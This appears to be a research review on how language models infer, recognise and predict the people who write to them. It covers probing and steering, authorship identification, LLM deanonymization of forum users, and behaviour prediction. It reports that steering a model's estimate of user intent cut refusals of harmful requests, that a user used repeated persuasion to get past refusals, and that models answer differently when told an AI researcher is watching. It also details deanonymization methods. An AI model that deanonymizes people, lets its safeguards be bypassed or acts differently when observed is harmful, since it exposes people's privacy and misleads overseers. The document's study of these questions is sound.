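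Errors are also an unreliable guide to what a network lacks. The taxi network had a good map, but it made illegal turns because it sometimes tracked its position on the map incorrectly, so it was still a bad navigator. The first linear probes for the Othello board did badly because they classified pieces as black or white instead of as belonging to the player to move or the opponent. Ruling out a map requires searching for several possible encodings and, preferably, explaining the errors in a way that can be tested by intervention.

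These methods worked because the experimenters had a complete list of squares or intersections to search for. No such list exists for the worlds people write about, which include the writers' beliefs and intentions.

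## Whether language models work out who is writing

A text may show that its writer is a teenager, that its writer is a particular novelist, or that its writer is angry. Evidence that a language model can infer one of these things isn't evidence that it can infer the others, so it helps to separate three abilities:

- *Inferring attributes* means estimating facts such as the writer's age, gender or occupation. To test it, researchers need texts by people whose attributes they know, and a simple baseline, such as word counts, to compare the model with.
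- *Recognising a writer* means naming the person. The texts must be new to the model, and the researchers must count wrong names as well as right ones. A program that answers "Stephen King" every time will sometimes be right.
- *Representing a state of mind* means tracking what the writer believes, wants or feels at that point in the text. This is the hardest to test, because a state of mind can change from one sentence to the next and there is usually no record of it.

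A person model must also be something the system uses, so the strongest evidence comes from interventions.

### Age, gender, education and income

In an early study, *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues reported that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from their writing with high accuracy. As Lermen, Swanson and colleagues point out in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), the models used clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but found them far more cheaply.

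Answers like these do not show what happens inside the network. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the 13-billion-parameter chatbot Llama-2-Chat. They could not find real conversations labelled with the users' attributes, so they had chatbots write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users, each from a given age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic class. The probes identified the user's group with 94% to 98% accuracy.

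Garg compared these probe scores with a floor, the accuracy possible without the network. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases in the same conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98, and every probe score fell within the classifier's margin of error. The chatbots had written the imaginary users to reveal their attributes, so the network could add almost nothing. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out a representation of the user. The floor dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90 when Garg trained the classifier on one chatbot's conversations and tested it on another's, so a probe tested that way would have more room to score above the floor.

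Chen and colleagues also tried their probes on 19 volunteers, who asked the chatbot about outfits, travel and exercise. After six turns, the probes were right about age group, gender and education 78% of the time, which surprised several of the volunteers. But all 19 had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. A program that ignored the conversation and always answered "adult, college-educated, female" would have scored about 86%, assuming neither of the two oldest volunteers was over 64.

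Their interventions are better evidence. For each attribute they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They pushed the activations towards one group, then towards a contrasting one, and had GPT-4 judge which answer suited which group. GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, where guessing would have got half right. In one case the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers pushed its activations towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

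These results show that certain directions in the activations affect the chatbot's answers, but those directions may not represent the user. Adding the "female" direction, for example, might lead the chatbot to mention feminine subjects no matter who is asking. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, later reported similar directions in several other chatbots, but this does not settle whether the directions represent the user.

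Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, raised a related objection that Chen and colleagues' imaginary users revealed themselves mostly through stereotypes, which makes the effect of the stereotypes impossible to isolate. They therefore built 14,000 conversations from templates, controlling both what users said about themselves and which foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits they mentioned. All three chatbots they tested inferred demographic groups from stereotyped items alone, especially gender and race. Sometimes the stereotype overrode what the user had said. In one example, a user said he was male and then talked about hobbies such as clothing design, and the chatbot inferred that he was a woman. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction brought the chatbot's estimate back to the stated identity. The chatbots evidently kept a crude estimate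 of who the user was.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, worked mainly with real conversations and adversarial prompts. They gave a chatbot each text, asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They then trained a program to compress the chatbot's activations into a summary of 128 numbers. They inserted this summary into a second copy of the chatbot that had not received the conversation, and training adjusted the summary until the second copy gave nearly the same answers about the user.

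Next they edited the summary, for example by moving it from values typical of male users towards values typical of female users. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this changed 78% of the answers, compared with 21% for an edit of the same size based on the full activations and 13% for a random edit. The edits to the summary also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time.

Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on explicit self-descriptions scored about 0.98 out of 1 on similar texts but only about 0.4 on the natural ones, so results from artificial conversations may carry over poorly to ordinary ones. They used the chatbot's answers about the user as their standard, so the experiment shows that the chatbot has an estimate and can use it, but doesn't test whether the estimate is right.

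### Intentions and moods

The 13 attributes in that study included the user's emotional state and whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. Holmov and colleagues gave the Llama model harmful requests and shifted its estimate of the user's intent from adversarial towards benign. The share of requests it refused fell from 98% to 62%, although their wording stayed the same. Shifting its estimate of the user's gender had about as much effect as a random change.

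Holding the text fixed and changing only the estimate is the right kind of test for a state of mind. But the direction the researchers called intent might partly represent how dangerous the request is. Over half of the texts they used to build the summary were adversarial prompts from a collection made for safety research, where hostile users and harmful requests tend to go together. Separating intent from danger would require identical questions from users with different purposes, such as a worried parent and a poisoner who both ask which household chemicals are lethal.

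The representation also seems to have little detail. The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly manner were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (identical directions would have a similarity of 1). That looks more like a single scale from hostile to friendly than a picture of what a particular person wants.

All the systems in these studies had gone through post-training, so their estimates of users may not come from learning to predict text. The sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found is clearer evidence that text prediction can produce such estimates, because their network had learned only to predict reviews. However, the unit captured just one aspect of a reviewer's mood.

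None of these experiments tested whether a model tracks a writer's mistaken beliefs. Suppose a model is given a message moving a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, followed by an email about the meeting from someone who missed that message. If the model tracks the writer's beliefs, it should predict that the writer will give the day as Tuesday.

### A journalist's unpublished drafts

The journalist Kelsey Piper tests new models by pasting in her unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model, began to answer correctly. She described the results in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*:

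| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 words of a column about political television | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | not given |
| College application essay from 15 years earlier | Piper | Piper | not given |

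The previous version, Opus 4.6, had attributed the film review to Elizabeth Sandifer. Piper had turned off Claude's memory of past conversations and used a private browsing mode. For the column, she got the same result from a friend's computer and from Anthropic's API, so information from her account probably doesn't explain it.

Claude could not identify Piper's friends who had published little under their own names, but some of its wrong guesses were people in the same social circle. Given messages that one friend had written in a private chat group, it named Piper and another member of the group, both close friends of the writer. It attributed a second friend's writing to a third. Piper thinks this happened because people pick up habits of style from their circle. If she is right, Claude recognised the social group but could not tell its members apart.

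The models' reasons were often nonsense. Claude said effective altruists, whose movement Piper has ties to, famously love the film she had reviewed, but she doubted that they do. ChatGPT said the college essay was clearly by someone who would go on to explain complex policy ideas for a living. Piper thinks the models make up such reasons after naming the writer. A correct name is still evidence that the text contained enough information to identify the writer, but the stated reason is weak evidence of what that information was.

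### Failed repetitions and rival explanations

Others repeated the test with mixed results. Stevens, in *Claude knows who you are*, describes himself as one of the most minor people to have written anything on the internet. Opus 4.7 reliably named him from two new paragraphs about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move, although he thinks at most three comments in its training data link him to the sport. Another user succeeded with only four of eight texts, and attributed those successes more to the subject than to the style.

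The ability seemed to disappear when Anthropic released Opus 4.8. Users reported that the new model refused far more often and usually guessed wrong when it did answer. One writer needed four rounds of persuasion before it guessed at all, and its first twenty names did not include the right one, although Opus 4.7 had succeeded with the same request. Yet Opus 4.8 had earlier named the same writer from 500 words of another draft.

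Anthropic might have trained the model to withhold names to protect privacy. This fits one user's observation that Claude's reasoning sometimes came close to the right person before Claude declined to answer. Alternatively, the model might have lost some of its ability to identify writers, and others pointed out that Opus 4.8 also did worse on unrelated tests. A handful of anecdotes isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

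The successes can also be explained without crediting the model with much skill. One reader of Piper's article suggested that Claude's training data included her earlier guessing games. If so, because few people ask chatbots to name the author of a draft, the request itself would raise the prior probability that Piper was the author, without making the text a better match for her. This might also explain why Claude named her as the author of her friend's messages. It explains Stevens's result less well, because he could not get Claude to name him from his instructions without the two paragraphs.

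The subject of a text can also reveal who wrote it. Piper's college essay was about competitive debating, which she had written about elsewhere. Another reader found that personal settings can interfere. Claude at first gave him other names, mostly from a list of favourite writers saved in his preferences. After he deleted the list, it repeatedly named Piper.

### Recognition on a larger scale

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that avoids most of these problems. One of the researchers had been a programme chair of ICML, a machine-learning conference, and had permission to study 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 people wrote for it in 2020. The conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. Each model received one review and had to name the reviewer, without web search or a list of candidates.

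Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, identified the correct reviewer 55% of the time. Choosing at random from the 3,342 reviewers would succeed about 0.03% of the time. Opus 5.5 scored 49%, models from Google and OpenAI scored 38% and 22%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only one with public weights, scored 5%. Later Claude models can clearly identify writers from their text, whatever happened in Opus 4.8. A tendency to guess people who play guessing games cannot explain success with so many different reviewers.

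Fable 5.2 was rarely confident when it named the wrong author. Across the study's collections of recent public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it gave its answer a probability of at least 25%. Only 0.3% of its answers were wrong and given a probability of at least 80%. A model that simply favoured famous names would make many more confident mistakes.

Recognition depended heavily on how much of the person's writing the model had read. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments from Reddit users with over 500 posts in the same forum during the previous year, but only 2% of comments from users with none. Desai and colleagues also had models rate their familiarity with each name from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of ICML reviews by people whose names it rated 3, and for none by people whose names it rated 0. This is consistent with Claude's failure to name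 Piper's friends.

Refusals were rare but depended on how the researchers accessed the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when they used Anthropic's coding tool, compared with 14 when they used the API. A missing answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, which is another reason for caution about the failures of Opus 4.8.

Several comparisons help to separate subject from style as clues to who wrote a text. Opus 5.5 was asked to name two researchers who worked on the problem in each of 34 recent research papers, given either five topic keywords or the title and abstract. It named an author of 12% of the papers from the keywords and 53% from the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and asked for the author, it was right for 76%. Some of that last improvement may come from content rather than style, since a full paper describes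 methods and previous work that an abstract leaves out. Citations can be an especially strong clue. Among published reviews in other fields, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not.

The researchers also had a Gemini model rewrite texts to disguise the style while keeping the meaning. On a smaller set of private reviews, the average accuracy of two otherwise successful models fell from about 41% to 15%. On papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. Style therefore seems to matter a lot for identifying who wrote a review, while content is enough for many papers.

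The models' explanations were better than those Piper had received. A search-based check found support for 96% of the checkable claims in explanations from four models. But even a true statement about a writer may not be what led the model to name them.

### Identifying people from what they say

A model can also identify people almost entirely from the facts they reveal. Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model condensed each user's posts into a description of their career, interests and background, without names or other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to work out who the person was.

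The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, a recall of 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly declined to answer in the remaining cases, so 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision). Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. Lermen and colleagues warn that these users were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous, because they had not hidden their identities.

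A larger experiment without web search tested methods of matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, a system based on language models found 45% of the matches. An older statistical method, adapted from one that had identified Netflix customers by their film ratings, found 0.1%. Most of the improvement came from having a model reason about the most likely candidates. A simple search for similar descriptions found only 4% at the same precision.

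Picking out one account among 89,000 takes 16.4 bits of information, and a job title, a city and a former employer may easily supply that much. Another of their experiments shows how such clues add up. They split Reddit users' posts between two sets of film forums and tried to match the halves using opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

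The main tests of recognition thus gave the models very different clues:

| Test | What the model received | Web search | Writer's own style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper's tests | One passage | No | Visible |
| Desai and colleagues, ICML reviews | One review | No | Visible |
| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News users | A description based on many posts | Yes | Mostly removed |

The 67% from Hacker News is not comparable with the 55% from the ICML reviews, because success on Hacker News shows skill at collecting facts and checking them against the web. It is weak evidence that a model can recognise a person's writing style.

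### Whether a fingerprint is enough

A system can name a writer without modelling the person. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, identified authors long before language models existed, partly by counting common words. According to Desai and colleagues, a method published in 2003 could identify who wrote 40% to 45% of research papers from their reference lists. It did not represent what the writers knew or wanted. A language model could likewise connect a pattern of punctuation, phrasing and favourite subjects with a name.

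Ordinary training rewards a network for learning such connections. On many web pages the author's name follows the text, so predicting the name means recognising the author. On others the name comes first, and the network must predict what that person will write. The name itself saves few bits, as the sum over writers showed, so most of the benefit comes from knowing how the person writes.

Desai and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of knowledge go together. They gave Opus 5.5 only the name of a Reddit account and its forum, and had it write two comments in that user's style. They then asked it who had written each comment. It named the right user from at least one imitation for 45% of the accounts that it rated as familiar and had identified from real comments. The figure was 4% for familiar accounts that it had failed to identify from real comments, and zero for accounts that were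 neither familiar nor identified.

So the model can use at least some of its information about a writer both to recognise that person's text and to produce similar text. A predictor needs this kind of information to adapt to whoever is writing, and a list of names would not provide it. But the test was partly circular, because the same model wrote the imitations and judged them. It might have reproduced a few telltale phrases and subjects and then recognised them.

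Models also use a person's identity once they are given it. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues showed this in 2026 by telling 24 models who the user was. When told the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, 22 of the models reported less confidence that they would do what they had said they would in an ethical dilemma. In the main experiment, on Claude Sonnet 5, confidence fell by five percentage points. Naming invented people with the same employers as well-known AI researchers had a similar but smaller effect, so the models may be responding partly to a type of person. The rate at which models mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning ranged from 64% for GLM-4.6, an older model, to under 3% for the newest GPT and Claude models.

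Zhong and colleagues supplied the writer's identity directly, so their experiment does not show that models infer it from style and then use it. Testing both steps together would require intervening on a model that had identified a writer from the text alone. If changing the model's internal representation of the writer's identity, with the text held fixed, also changed its predictions about what that person knows or wants, a stylistic fingerprint would no longer be enough to explain those predictions.

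## How well models predict a particular person's words and choices

A model that can identify the author of an anonymous review may still be unable to predict what that reviewer will say next. A more direct test of person modelling is to give a model someone's history and measure how much its predictions of what that person does improve.

How well a model predicts a person depends on what counts as a correct prediction. Suppose a friend texts Maya to ask if she is coming to dinner on Friday. Someone who knows Maya well might be sure that she will make an excuse and fairly sure that the excuse will be work, but have no chance of guessing that she will write "ugh, drowning in slides, raincheck?" If Maya could only tap yes or no, that person would nearly always guess right. Researchers can score the exact words, the meaning of the message, its function in the conversation or a choice among fixed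 options. The same knowledge of Maya could look almost useless when they score exact words and impressive when they score a choice among fixed options.

A high score is also weak evidence of knowledge about Maya unless it beats two simple baselines, so a model should be judged by its gain over both. *Generic prediction* uses the situation but nothing about the person. For example, it would predict that someone turning down dinner will give a polite excuse, because most people do. *Continuity* assumes that people will keep doing what they are doing, which is usually right over a few seconds.

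### Exact words

Training a separate model on each of several authors is one way to measure how predictable a person's wording is. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* for eight authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on about 643,000 tokens by each author, then measured every model's loss on a held-out book by each author. In all ten repetitions of the experiment, the model trained on the book's own author had the lowest loss.

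Subject matter does not fully explain this. L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson both wrote books about the land of Oz, yet the models told them apart, even on books set elsewhere. Stropkay and colleagues also repeated the training on altered texts. Models trained on texts that kept only common function words, such as "the" and "of", reliably distinguished five of the eight authors. Models trained on only the other words distinguished six, and models trained on only the parts of speech distinguished three.

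Each single-author model had learned English only from one author's books. A large general model has already learned most of what Austen shares with other writers, so the differences between single-author models do not show how many bits her earlier books would take off its prediction loss. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey of methods for identifying authors, calls for a controlled comparison of author-specific neural models with the alternatives.

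*Human Language Modeling* (2022) comes closer to an estimate in bits. An ordinary GPT-2 model, adapted to the same kind of text, had a perplexity of 48.5 on writing by people absent from its training data. A modified version that also drew on each person's earlier writing had a perplexity of 27.5. The difference in loss is

log₂(48.5 ÷ 27.5) = 0.82 bits per token

The saving of 820 bits per thousand tokens is large, but it is probably too high as an estimate for current models. The two networks differed in design as well as in the text they were given, so part of the gain may not come from personal history. GPT-2 was also a weak model, and a stronger one would infer more about the writer from the current text.

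In *Limits to Predicting Online Speech Using Large Language Models*, Remeli, Hardt and Williamson (2024) measured how much a user's earlier posts help a model predict that user's new ones. They collected 6.25 million posts by more than 5,000 users of X and people in their social circles, and tested three models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Any extra text can help a model, if only by showing it what a typical post looks like, so they also tried posts by the user's circle and by random users. The user's own posts helped more than those of the circle, which is good evidence that the models picked up something specific to the person.

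Even so, the posts remained about as hard to predict as financial news is without context. Much of the remaining uncertainty came from hashtags and mentions of other accounts, which are hard to predict without knowing what the user has just read. There is still no good estimate of how many bits of uncertainty a person's history removes for today's leading models.

### The meaning of the next message

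A prediction can capture what a person says without matching their wording. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) scored predictions by meaning and tested how much it helps to know what the person is thinking. While doing everyday tasks with a chatbot, 1,058 participants noted why they had sent a message or what they thought of an answer. The chatbot could not see these notes.

Three models then predicted each user's next message, first from the conversation alone and then with the notes added. Another model rated how close each prediction came to the real message, from 0 to 100. A rating of 25 meant a vague connection, and 50 meant that the prediction captured part of the message but missed its core.

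| Model | Conversation only | With the user's thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 22.1 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 | 35.5 |
| Average | 21.6 | 30.6 |

The nine-point gain supports Sutskever's claim that what people write depends on hidden thoughts, and that a predictor would do better if it could work them out. But the models were not good at this. When Jin and colleagues asked them to infer the notes from the conversation, the models averaged 2.9 out of 5 for users' reasons and 2.5 for users' reactions, where 3 meant a partial match.

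The experiment probably overstates how much an ordinary thought helps prediction, because Jin and colleagues kept only the cases in which a model had rated the notes informative. Some notes may also have nearly given away the next message. For example, a user who reads a list of hotels and thinks that they are all too expensive will probably ask for cheaper ones. An average of 30.6 is low given these advantages, and it means that the models usually missed the core of the user's message even when they were given the user's latest thoughts.

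*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports a similar effect on loss. A model trained to write the user's side of conversations predicted real users' messages better when it also received a general description of what the user wanted. Neither experiment gave the models a long personal history, so both measure only how much it helps to know someone's present aims.

### The function of a reply

Friends can often tell that someone is about to change the subject or back down without knowing what words they will use. *Before You Say It* (Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn to do this. Fourteen people wore a smartwatch that recorded their conversations for seven to ten days, producing over 1,000 hours of speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to describe the function of a person's next turn, such as deflecting a question or offering advice, given the conversation so far.

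The researchers compared several ways of supplying the person's history. The most successful method had a model first turn past conversations into rules with exceptions. One rule might be that the person deflects when challenged by someone in authority, but not by a peer. GPT-5 rated from 0 to 1 how well each prediction matched a description of the actual reply.

| Information about the person | Score |
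|---|---|
| None beyond the current conversation | 0.463 |
| Transcripts of earlier conversations | 0.502 |
| Rules drawn from earlier conversations | 0.597 |
| Rules drawn from another participant's conversations | 0.460 |

The gain of 0.134 over generic prediction came from facts about the particular person. Another participant's rules made no difference (last row), though they should have helped too if the rules worked only by making the model reason more about psychology.

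In one example, a participant who tended to hold back ideas from a supervisor was asked whether anything was missing from a plan. Without any history, the model predicted that the participant would suggest something. With the rules, it correctly predicted that the participant would agree.

People also preferred these predictions. Forty independent raters judged 200 situations and ranked the rule-based prediction first among four methods 43% of the time. For one participant, however, the method did worse than the alternatives.

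Samaradivakara and colleagues also reported a score of 0.858, compared with 0.607 without history, for habits that participants said they wanted to change. This test favoured the method because it covered only habits that the method had already found, at moments it had classified as relevant to them. A program that learned only each person's most frequent kind of reply might have achieved part of the gain in the main result, so that result doesn't show how much more the rules capture.

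### The next action

Most of what people do leaves no text behind. In *NextMe-800*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) used camera glasses to record about 800 hours of one volunteer's life over 126 days. A model turned the video into written descriptions at five levels of detail, from actions lasting about five seconds, such as opening an app, to activities lasting about 39 minutes, such as doing homework. Other models then read the 50 most recent events and predicted the next one or the next ten.

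The researchers scored each prediction by how similar in meaning it was to the real event, on a scale where 0 is a random guess and 1 is a perfect match. On the volunteer's data, the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 0.381 for the next event, compared with 0.206 for a program that repeated the last event.

That comparison favoured the model, because it made three guesses and only the best one counted, whereas the repeating program made one. The model's highest-probability guess alone scored 0.278, which reduces its lead over the repeating program from 0.175 to 0.072. For predictions ten events ahead, the best single-guess score was 0.171, compared with 0.127 for the repeating program.

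Continuity also explains why short actions were easier to predict than long activities:

| Average length of event | Repeating the last event | Gemini 4 Carbon, best of three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.329 | 0.510 | 0.181 |
| 1 minute | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.165 |
| 7.5 minutes | 0.200 | 0.355 | 0.155 |
| 24 minutes | 0.171 | 0.346 | 0.175 |
| 39 minutes | 0.101 | 0.301 | 0.200 |

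The model's score falls steadily as events get longer, but its lead over the repeating program hardly changes. Somebody who is typing will probably still be typing five seconds later, which raises any predictor's score.

A good predictor could infer a lot from the last few events of a stranger's day, so these results don't show how much the model gained from knowing the volunteer. Meng and colleagues tested this by varying the length of the history they gave another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For five-second actions, the model scored 0.526 with ten earlier events and 0.547 with the longest history, of up to about 30,000 events. Ten events cover less than a minute and 30,000 cover more than 40 hours, so nearly all the useful information was in the last minute.

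Longer activities are a fairer test of knowledge about a particular person. Most of the improvement also came within the first hundred events, but a hundred 39-minute activities span about ten days of recording, which is long enough to reveal a routine.

When the model predicted the volunteer's own speech, its score fell from 0.266 with ten events of history to 0.163 with the longest history, although the test included only 27 utterances. The model guessed actual sentences when the history was short, but gave safe descriptions when it was long, such as that the volunteer would keep discussing the topic. The score recovered when the researchers told the model to predict specific words, so the long history had changed how the model guessed rather than destroyed useful information. Meng and colleagues conclude that a long history makes the broad activity unmistakable but leaves the exact next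 utterance highly uncertain.

### Answers to fixed questions

Survey questions remove the problem of wording, and researchers can ask them twice to measure how consistent people are. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) reviews several attempts to predict individuals' answers. The best known is by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built an AI agent from each interview. The agents gave exactly the same answer as their human counterparts 65.7% of the time. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

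Dividing the first figure by the second gives 83%, close to the 85% in Park and colleagues' original paper. Agents given only a participant's age, gender, race and politics reached 71% in that paper, so the interviews added about 14 points.

A score of 85% does not mean that the agents were 85% of the way to perfect prediction. Suppose someone is undecided about a question and answers yes on 80% of occasions, independently each time. The chance that two answers match is

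0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

But a predictor that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, and dividing that accuracy by the person's own consistency would give a score of 118%. How often people repeat their answers is a useful reference point, but a perfect predictor could be right more often than that.

Many surveys ask people to choose a point on a scale, and researchers often give partial credit for near misses. The usual score is

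1 − (average distance from the true answer ÷ length of the scale)

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 6 is off by one-sixth of the scale's range and scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Dahiya lists three earlier systems that scored between 0.717 and 0.748 on this measure. A program with no information about any individual can score as high. If 40% of people choose the middle of a five-point scale, 20% choose each of the points beside it and 10% choose each end, a program that always predicts the middle is off by an average of 0.8 points out of a possible 4, so it scores 0.80.

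Digital twins, which are models given a real person's earlier survey answers, show that this is a practical problem. In one large study that Dahiya describes, the twins scored 0.748, but on new material their answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with those of their human counterparts. Their answers were plausible for the population but mostly failed to capture how one person differed from another.

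Dahiya's own system, Anacreon, scored 0.775. It groups people by how they write and trains a separate model for each group, an approach called a mixture of minds. The test covered owners of small businesses that take card payments in person. On multiple-choice questions, the typical model chose the right answer 67.9% of the time, slightly more often than Park and colleagues' agents, but the two systems answered different questions.

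This is weak evidence about predicting individuals because each of the 400 models represents a group of similar writers. Dahiya had also already discarded groups whose models failed to train well. A language model wrote the survey questions from opinions it found in people's later writing, so the test covered only opinions that people had chosen to express. To stop models from scoring well by always agreeing, Dahiya included a positive and a negative version of every question with a non-neutral answer. Always choosing the middle of the five-point scale would score at most 0.75 on those questions, so Anacreon probably did somewhat better than that.

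In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The training data contained more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than psychologists' specialised models did in nearly every experiment. Bowers and colleagues objected that accurate prediction did not make Centaur a model of the human mind. In a test of short-term memory, for example, it could recall as many as 256 digits, far more than a person can.

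Centaur receives a participant's earlier choices in the same experiment, so it can adapt to that person, but it also learns how people in general behave in such tasks. The finding that it predicts choices better than the specialised models does not show how much of its accuracy comes from adapting to the individual and how much from learning general behaviour.

### Missing information, weak models and the entropy floor

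Models can predict many of a person's stable opinions, and they predict the function of a reply noticeably better with the right personal history than without it. They predict a person's next action only modestly better than a baseline that assumes the person will continue as before. They usually miss the main point of the next message, and its exact words remain hard to predict even with a long history. The remaining errors could come from models making poor use of the information they have, or from the entropy floor, which is the unpredictability that no model can remove.

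In the smartwatch study, Gemini scored 0.597 when given rules drawn from a person's conversations and 0.502 when given the transcripts themselves. The transcripts contained most or all of the information behind the rules, so the result is clear evidence that the model failed to use information it had. Most of these experiments also used assistant models, which may predict people less well than base models do.

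ThoughtTrace shows the effect of missing information. The same models scored higher when given users' thoughts, extra context that lowers the entropy floor. A better model could infer some of those thoughts from the conversation, but several thoughts often fit the same words.

In a small test by Meng and colleagues, the volunteer and four other participants predicted everyday actions at 24 moments, after watching the preceding 30 seconds of video and reading the same 50 events as the models. The other participants scored 0.280 on average, the volunteer scored 0.336, and the best model scored 0.349. Twenty-four moments are too few to establish whether the volunteer or the model predicts better.

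Still, the volunteer had months of personal knowledge and had lived through the moments in question. If that helped so little, much of the remaining error probably comes from interruptions and passing impulses that nobody could have foreseen from the record. This result does not set a lower limit on the error, because people may be poor at predicting themselves. Meng and colleagues also point out that people often switch tasks because of something they see, and the models received only written descriptions. A model that could watch the video might anticipate some of those switches.

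*Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017) estimates the uncertainty of a social media user's next word, given their past posts, at about 6.6 bits, a perplexity of about 97. By the same estimate, an ideal predictor using only those posts would guess the next word correctly about 53% of the time. A language model can also draw on information about English and current events, so the lowest loss it could achieve should be lower, but nobody knows by how much. We therefore can't tell how much of a model's loss on a person's exact words is error rather than unavoidable uncertainty.

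## How closely prediction loss tracks benchmark scores

Some researchers claim that a program's accuracy at predicting text in general is a measure of its intelligence. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney argued for this in 1999, when he proposed text compression as a test for artificial intelligence. His argument began with Alan Turing's test, in which a machine must hold a written conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's. A program that knew the true probability of every possible human conversation could pass by giving likely replies, and it would also compress text as far as possible. Unlike Turing's test, compression gives an exact number and doesn't need a judge.

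The AI researcher Marcus Hutter turned the idea into a contest in 2006. The Hutter Prize pays anyone who beats the record for compressing an extract, now a billion bytes long, from English Wikipedia. The decompression program counts towards the total size, which rules out large language models such as Chinchilla, because Chinchilla takes up far more space than the text.

The modern version of the claim is that language models with lower loss also score higher on benchmarks, which test tasks other than predicting running text. This version leaves out the size of the program.

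### Compression and scores across 31 models

The best-known test of this claim is *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested 31 public base models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. They measured compression on a matching kind of text for each area: web pages, code from GitHub, and mathematics papers. They collected roughly 100 to 130 million characters of each, all from June to October 2023. This was the newest text then available, so the models were unlikely to have trained on it. Every model had the same context length of 1,900 tokens, because a longer context would have lowered its loss. The researchers reported compression in bits per character, which for English text is almost the same as bits per byte.

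Across all three areas, models with lower bits per character tended to have higher average scores, with a correlation of −0.93. A correlation of −1 would mean that all the models lay exactly on a falling straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The models' scores typically differed from the fitted line by 3.1 percentage points.

One way to interpret a correlation is to pick two models at random and ask how often the one with the lower loss also has the higher score. If both quantities have roughly bell-shaped distributions, then

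share of pairs in the right order ≈ 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where *r* is the size of the correlation without its sign. The last column of this table applies the formula to Huang and colleagues' results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with bits per character | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene | −0.881 | 84% |
| TriviaQA | Recalling facts | −0.951 | 90% |
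| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | −0.890 | 85% |
| Average of all 12 | | −0.93 | 88% |

The results for the three named benchmarks come from 19 general-purpose models, because the other 12 specialised in code or mathematics and were tested only in their own area.

Huang and colleagues suggested a reason for each of the two weaker correlations. On HellaSwag, the models' average accuracy already exceeded 80%, which left little room for them to differ. MMLU draws on exams and textbooks, which do not closely resemble ordinary web pages. When the researchers measured compression on textbooks instead, the correlation with MMLU strengthened to −0.930.

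Compression tracked benchmark scores much less closely when the text did not match the task, as when mathematics scores were compared with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. For a benchmark that required models to solve mathematics problems by writing programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than compression of either alone. These results suggest that a model that predicts a certain kind of text well tends to do well on tasks that involve similar text. They do not support using a single compression number as a measure of intelligence.

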